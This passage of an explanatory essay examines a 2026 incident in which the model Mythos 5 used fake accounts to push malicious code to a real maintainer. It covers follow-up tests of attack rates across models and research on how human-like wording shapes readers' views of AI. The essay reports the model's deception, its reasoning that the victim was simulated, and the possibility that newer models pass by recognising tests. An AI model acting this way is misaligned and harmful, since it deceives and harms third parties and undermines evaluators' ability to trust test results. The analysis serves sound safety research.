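The last result gives Summerfield and colleagues some support, since an explicit order stopped the model most of the time, but not always. The comparison with an actor also becomes strained, because an actor who learns that the stage pistol is loaded stops pulling the trigger, while Mythos 5 carried on despite having equivalent information, though alongside statements that contradicted it.

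### Which words does the evidence support?

The experiments don't show that Mythos 5 aimed to harm the maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues think it more likely that training had favoured completing tasks, though they admit that their evidence for this is indirect. They also examined the reasoning that the models wrote while working. Possible harm to real people came up in 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model.

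When Mythos 5 did discuss the maintainer, its arguments were often poor. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary mistakes should sometimes support the opposite conclusion, so the researchers call this "motivated reasoning", which they define as reasoning that wrongly concludes that the current approach is acceptable. "Reckless" might be the nearest everyday word for a model that can identify the danger when asked but proceeds anyway.

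Dishonesty is easier to establish than an aim to harm. Summerfield and colleagues say that deception requires an agent to mislead another while privately knowing the truth. Mythos 5 had created the accounts itself, so the impression they gave contradicted its own record. That would be true even if the maintainer had been a character in the exercise. In the reruns, the model kept going even in versions where it described the maintainer as real when asked. This helps answer the objection that lying to a fictional character is no worse than bluffing at poker.

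Nothing comparable was possible in Gathering, where an agent couldn't send a message, remember what it had done or answer a question about its rival. Loukides wrote in 2017 that he saw no reason for an AI to learn that anything in its world was more than "just bits". Mythos 5 could at least state the difference between a real person and a simulated one, so researchers could compare its statements with its actions.

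Whether the conduct reflected a disposition is a separate question. AISI's *Incident Report* found unsanctioned actions in only 10 of 122 runs across several models. Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated security exercises, each with an outside party the model was not supposed to attack, and tested eight models, including Anthropic's Opus and Mythos models and OpenAI's GPT models.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
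|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

This is fairly good evidence that Mythos 5 has a tendency that extends beyond a single bad run, at least in security exercises. The researchers don't claim that the tendency extends to other kinds of work.

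The last two rows show why a rate is a poor guide to a disposition. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because an attack looked impractical, so it might attack in a setting where attacking is easier. Similarly, a Gathering agent that has learned not to shoot because apples are plentiful might shoot in a different setting, and only testing it there can settle the question.

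These results have their own weaknesses. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its actions, as Summerfield and colleagues warn and Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so its 32% may be a poor guide to how it would act on the real internet. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that someone was testing their conduct, while Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models' better results could therefore reflect either improved behaviour or an improved ability to recognise tests.

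Some of the coverage repeated the habits of the 2017 reporting. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) called Mythos 5 "the most aggressive model tested", which is correct as a description of a pattern, since Mythos 5 attacked more often than any of the others. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) went further. Showing no mercy means recognising that someone is at your mercy and refusing to spare them, and the investigation found no such refusal. The full headline also says the attack continued "even when tests flagged the risk to real people", but those warnings appeared in the simulated reruns, months after the real attack.

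### Real harm is not a metaphor

It would be just as wrong to dismiss the incident because a language model can't be dishonest in the way a person can. REINS's remark that the program "optimises a function" fits the training of Mythos 5 about as well as it fits the agents in Gathering. Anyone who installed the malicious code would have had the same problem regardless of the model's intentions. A tag in Gathering makes a program miss some apples, and its effects end with the game, whereas the maintainer was a person with users who relied on the project.

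The word "simulated" can be an excuse in the same way. Mythos 5 often described its real target as simulated, and a monitor that accepted this could have let the attack through. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct in a test as important evidence even when the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

People can restrict what a model can do without first settling its motives. Järviniemi and colleagues write that test environments should prevent harm even if a model attempts it, which is close to Loukides's advice about guns. In Gathering, the gun was one of eight actions, and a programmer could have deleted it in a minute. In July 2026, the comparable capabilities were an internet connection and the ability to write code, which also make such a model useful.

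## Does human wording change what readers believe about AI?

No published study seems to have measured how the 2017 coverage changed people's opinions of AI, and there are only scattered reactions from readers. Goh wrote in *Research #4*, an undated post on a Singapore university's student site, that an article about AI turning "aggressive" helped to "build and reinforce" the concept of a film in which an AI might be "conscious" enough to protect its own existence. The article supported a concept Goh already had. People who post about a news story are also a poor guide to the many readers who don't.

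Experiments with other texts give a better idea of how the coverage could have affected readers. They suggest that human-like verbs matter less than critics tend to assume, at least after a single reading, and that a text's claims matter more than these verbs.

### Triangles that fight

People readily see aggression in moving shapes, even when nobody has described the shapes to them. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a side that opens like a door. They asked 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 saw living beings, mostly people, and all reported that the two triangles fought.

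A second group in the same study gave a more striking result, but it is weaker evidence because Heider and Simmel had told these women to treat the shapes as people. Their questions included what kind of person the large triangle was and why the two triangles fought. Of the 36 women, 35 called the large triangle aggressive or used a related word, such as "bully", "irritable" or "possessive".

A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two again saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner escaping from an executioner, and in another, a father who hardly fought back. The triangle looked the same, so viewers must have inferred much of its character from the order of the movements.

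DeepMind's video of Gathering similarly shows coloured squares that fire and vanish. Someone who watched it without a caption would probably have seen a fight too, so the press wasn't the only source of the idea that the agents were hostile.

However, people can describe a shape as a bully without believing that it has a temper. One viewer wrote a mock melodrama about a villain and two lovers "in the two-dimensional world", and apologised for not having caught the exact conversation. Heider and Simmel wrote that the triangles "fight" and that the large one "wins", because they thought a purely geometrical description would be too hard to follow. Unlike the film's viewers, readers of a news report can't see the squares and judge for themselves. If they read that an AI "feels" something, they may reasonably take it as information about the AI.

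### What a headline does to the rest of the article

Most of the 2017 articles with alarming headlines also described Wolfpack, the hunting game. Psychologists have studied, using other news stories, whether the body of an article is enough to correct its headline.

Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, tested headlines that were true but emphasised a minor part of the story. According to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, 51 Australian students read invented articles, including one about a small recent rise in burglaries within a much larger long-term fall. Some saw the headline "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate" and others saw "Number of Burglaries Going Up". In a quiz afterwards, students who had seen misleading headlines averaged 46%, and the others averaged 58%. The difference is 12 percentage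 points, or about a fifth fewer correct answers, though Pacific Standard calls it "12 percent worse".

Headlines had a less consistent effect on what readers concluded. According to the New Yorker, quoted in StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014), readers of the factual articles still drew sound inferences because the mismatch between headline and article was obvious enough for them to correct for it. Ecker and colleagues report an effect on reasoning overall, so it presumably came from the opinion pieces they also tested, where the headline made no difference to memory.

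In a second experiment, 47 students read invented crime reports, each with a photograph of one of the people involved. When the headline was about the culprit, students formed a worse impression of the face in the photograph even if it belonged to the victim or the prosecutor.

HuffPost UK's article on the DeepMind study closely resembles the burglary article, with a headline about aggression above a text that also covered cooperation. Going by the burglary result, its readers would have remembered the Wolfpack half less well than if the headline had mentioned it, though they might still have worked out that the agents weren't always aggressive. But the headline research used small samples of students reading about crime and disasters, and everyone knows what a falling burglary rate means. Readers who had never heard of reinforcement learning would have been less able to notice a misleading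 headline.

None of this helps people who read only the headline. Ecker and colleagues write that "there can be little doubt" that such readers end up with misconceptions. They are surely right, but their experiments didn't test this.

### Do human-like descriptions increase trust?

Critics of human-like wording often worry that it makes people trust AI too much. Inie, Druga and colleagues tested this with 954 people in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024). They invented eight pairs of products, such as two shopping assistants or two systems for legal recommendations, and wrote two short pitches for each product. The human-like pitches used words such as "know", "choose", "neurons" and "tell" to describe the products, and the plain pitches avoided them. For each pair, participants saw one product with a human-like pitch and the other with a plain one, and picked the product they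 would be more likely to trust.

When thinking of their own use, participants picked the human-like pitch 2,544 times (51%) and the plain pitch 2,441 times (49%). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven.

Some products were exceptions. People preferred the human-like pitches for recommender systems, which suggest things to buy or watch, in 56% of choices. For drones, they picked the human-like pitch only 43% of the time in the first round, but this preference disappeared in a second round that used a different kind of human-like wording. Age also made a difference, mainly because people aged 61 to 65 strongly preferred the human-like pitches. With this many comparisons, a few differences will usually appear by chance, so the overall result is more reliable than these exceptions.

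Participants also had to choose a product even if they trusted neither, and many wrote that they had picked the lesser of two evils. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, reports similarly mixed results for human-like voices, appearance and framing. Several of the experiments it covers found no effect on trust, or an effect only under certain conditions.

### The closest test of AI news

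The closest test of critics' fears about news coverage is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). Between January and May 2026, the researchers gave American readers seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Half the packets used human-like wording, and half used plain wording with the same content. For example, readers of the human-like version were told that nobody understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while readers of the plain version were told that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

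Readers answered questions before and after reading, and the researchers used the answers to measure 13 opinions. These covered who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good or bad for society. A further 97 people read unedited articles about the dangers of AI, including one that compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. The study had 815 participants in all, after the researchers excluded people who failed a reading test.

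They analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses fit the data. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means the results are five times as likely if the wording makes no difference as if it does. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence.

| Comparison | Measures favouring no effect | Unclear | Measures favouring an effect |
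|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like or plain wording, all packets | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Human-like or plain wording, language models only | 7 | 5 | 1 (weakly) |
| Human-like or plain wording, recommendation systems only | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Before and after reading about the dangers of AI | 3 | 8 | 2 |

The wording made little or no difference. The articles about danger left readers with a clearly worse opinion of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000). They also lowered readers' confidence in safety testing, but this result is less certain because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order. Some of the change may come from the questions. This doesn't affect the comparison of wordings, because both groups answered the same questions.

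Even these articles produced no clear change in whether readers thought humans might lose control of AI. The group was small, so a real change could have gone undetected, but the result suggests that one alarming article doesn't easily overturn what people already think.

Hou and colleagues allow that wording may sometimes matter. Small effects could add up over years of reading, and their participants, who all lived in the United States and were recruited online, were not typical of the public.

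The experiment also applies only partly to the 2017 stories, because its two versions had the same content. WIRED's line about an AI that "feels like it's going to lose" has no plain equivalent, since the agents couldn't tell whether they were losing and the human wording added a false claim. In the experiment, claims about danger changed some opinions but verbs did not, so the invented warning from Google probably influenced readers more than any choice of verb. That is a guess from one experiment, but it is a reason to focus on the stories' factual errors.

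### Blame, threat and risk

Human-like wording may affect who gets blamed when something goes wrong, but the evidence is thin. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) had 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version the AI was the grammatical agent that "made an error", while in the other it was an instrument that a company had created. The students rated responsibility from 1 to 100.

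The average blame for the AI was 50 in the first version and 49 in the second. Petersen and Almor found an effect only when they took the students' experience with AI into account. Students with little experience blamed the AI more when it was the agent (p = 0.03), while those with more experience did not. In their statistical model, students also blamed the company less in the agent version, but the raw average for the company was slightly higher there (72 compared with 69).

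The two versions differed in more than grammar. Only the agent version called the advice an error, and only the instrument version mentioned "the company's data". Any difference in blame could come from those details.

Petersen and Almor describe another case in which experience may matter. Factory workers thought a robot was more human when they read that "Paul" waited patiently through the lunch break than when they read that "UR-5" was switched to idle mode. The effect did not appear in a later study with technology students, which used somewhat different methods.

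An earlier experiment used a stronger contrast and produced clearer results. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, described an AI either as a tool that an artist used or as an artist in its own right. Readers of the second description assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had built the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. Readers who treat a machine as an agent therefore don't necessarily hold its makers less responsible. If the same holds for Gathering, a reader who pictured an aggressive AI might have blamed DeepMind more.

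In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), Pauketat, Shank and colleagues ran four experiments with 2,702 people in total. They described an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to feel), both or neither. Describing it as autonomous made AI seem more threatening. Describing it as sentient had a smaller and inconsistent effect on threat, but did more to make people perceive a mind in AI and think it deserves moral consideration. Neither description had a consistent effect on support for regulating AI.

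These descriptions gave readers different facts about the AI, so they resemble the articles about danger more than a change of verbs. They are still relevant to the 2017 headlines, which described an AI that had feelings and attacked of its own accord. If the results carry over, the claim that it attacked of its own accord would have frightened people more than the claim that it had feelings. It is also the claim with some truth in it, since nobody programmed the agents to shoot their rivals. But Pauketat and colleagues found that describing an AI as sentient made people see it as more autonomous, so the claim about feelings could have added to the fear indirectly.

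Human-like qualities can also make AI seem safer. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people use a financial advice system with more and less human-like designs. People who found it more human-like trusted it more, and because of that trust they saw less risk in following its advice. But to people who knew a lot about finance, a more human-like system seemed riskier.

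Reani and colleagues changed the design of a chatbot that people used, not the description of a system they read about. Their analysis also relied on how human the chatbot seemed to each person, which researchers can't assign at random, and people inclined to trust a chatbot may also be inclined to find it human. Still, the direction of the result is a reason not to assume that human-like wording always alarms people, since a chatbot that seems kind is human-like, as is a game agent that seems vicious.

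### How common is human-like wording?

If the effect of human-like wording builds up slowly, it matters how much of it people read. *AnthroScore*, the automatic measure that gave news headlines higher scores than research abstracts, works by hiding a word. Its developers take a sentence about an algorithm, say, and remove the word "algorithm". A language model then estimates how likely the gap is to hold a human pronoun such as "she", and how likely it is to hold a non-human one such as "it". The score is

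ln (probability of a human pronoun ÷ probability of a non-human pronoun)

A score of 0 means human and non-human pronouns are equally likely, and a score of 1 means the human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely. In a random sample of sentences the average was −3.3, meaning a non-human pronoun was about 27 times as likely. Most technical writing therefore still clearly describes its subjects as things. The developers recommend particular care with verbs, for example writing "the model's performance is poor" instead of "the model struggles".

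Scores for research abstracts rose between 2007 and 2023, and papers about language models scored higher than others. Scores for headlines did not rise significantly. So researchers have been moving towards the way journalists already wrote. The headline data are much more limited, however, with about 3,000 mentions of technical systems compared with roughly 950,000 in the larger set of abstracts.

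The measure would also have missed the best-known phrases of 2017. Its main comparison uses eight search words, including "algorithm", "system", "model" and "network". None of the seven headlines that attributed a feeling or motive to DeepMind's AI contains any of these words, because their subject was "AI", "DeepMind" or "computers". The true gap between headlines and abstracts could therefore be larger than the published one.

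This background also complicates the experiment by Hou and colleagues. Their readers had already seen years of articles describing AI as thinking and deciding, so a few more pages may have had little further effect on their beliefs. Readers in 2017 had seen fewer such articles and might have reacted more strongly.

### Rewriting a headline

ScienceAlert's February 2017 headline, "Google's new AI has learned to become 'Highly Aggressive' in stressful situations", is partly right.

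| Original words | Problem | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "Google's new AI" | Suggests one powerful system, when these were small networks trained for one game | "AI players" |
| "has learned" | None | "learned" |
| "to become 'Highly Aggressive'" | Leaves out that the researchers were counting shots | "to shoot more" |
| "in stressful situations" | Nobody measured stress, and the phrase suggests a sudden change of mood | "trained in a game with scarce apples" |

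Put together, this gives:

**AI players trained in a game with scarce apples learned to shoot more**

That is 13 words, one more than the original. The word "trained" is the most important because it shows that apples were scarce during the agents' training. "AI players shot more when apples were scarce" would be shorter and livelier, but it would invite the old mistake of thinking that the agents shot more as the apples ran out.

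The new version is duller. Everyone knows what stress feels like, but few people care much about virtual apples. The original also tells a story about a character who changes under pressure, while the new one only compares two groups of programs. It also leaves out Google, which was much of the reason to click. An editor could fairly object that an accurate headline doesn't inform people if nobody opens the article. Some of the drama would remain anyway, since people who see a fight between cardboard triangles will easily imagine one between AI players that shoot.

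The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compiled AI as Normal Technology's checklist, *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, from more than 50 articles in five publications. The original headline falls into at least two of these pitfalls. It misstates what the study reports, and it attributes agency to AI by suggesting that a system turns aggressive by itself. "Highly aggressive" also comes close to a third pitfall, reusing a company's terms instead of describing how a tool works, though the term came from the research paper and not from publicity.

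The rewritten headline avoids the incorrect claim. Whether it avoids attributing agency is debatable, because "learned to shoot" still describes the programs as acting. But they did choose their own moves, and "trained" reminds readers that people set up the conditions. Both headlines also leave out limitations, which the first sentence of the article could include: "The programs played a simple computer game, and similar ones learned to hunt together when teamwork earned a larger reward."

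Kapoor and Narayanan's checklist fits this story imperfectly. It is mainly concerned with articles that oversell AI products, whereas the DeepMind coverage exaggerated a danger. It has no separate entry for reporting only half of a result, which was the main fault of the headlines about Gathering. It also includes robot pictures, which rewording can't fix, and it doesn't rank the pitfalls by how much they mislead readers. The evidence from Hou and colleagues suggests that an editor with little time should check the claims about the study before changing the verbs.

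Nobody has tested the two headlines on readers, but it would be easy to do. Half the participants could read an article under one headline, and the other half could read the same article under the other. Everyone would then say whether an AI that has behaved well for years is likely to attack others when supplies run low. If the original headline misleads people in the way its critics suppose, more people should answer yes in the group that read it.
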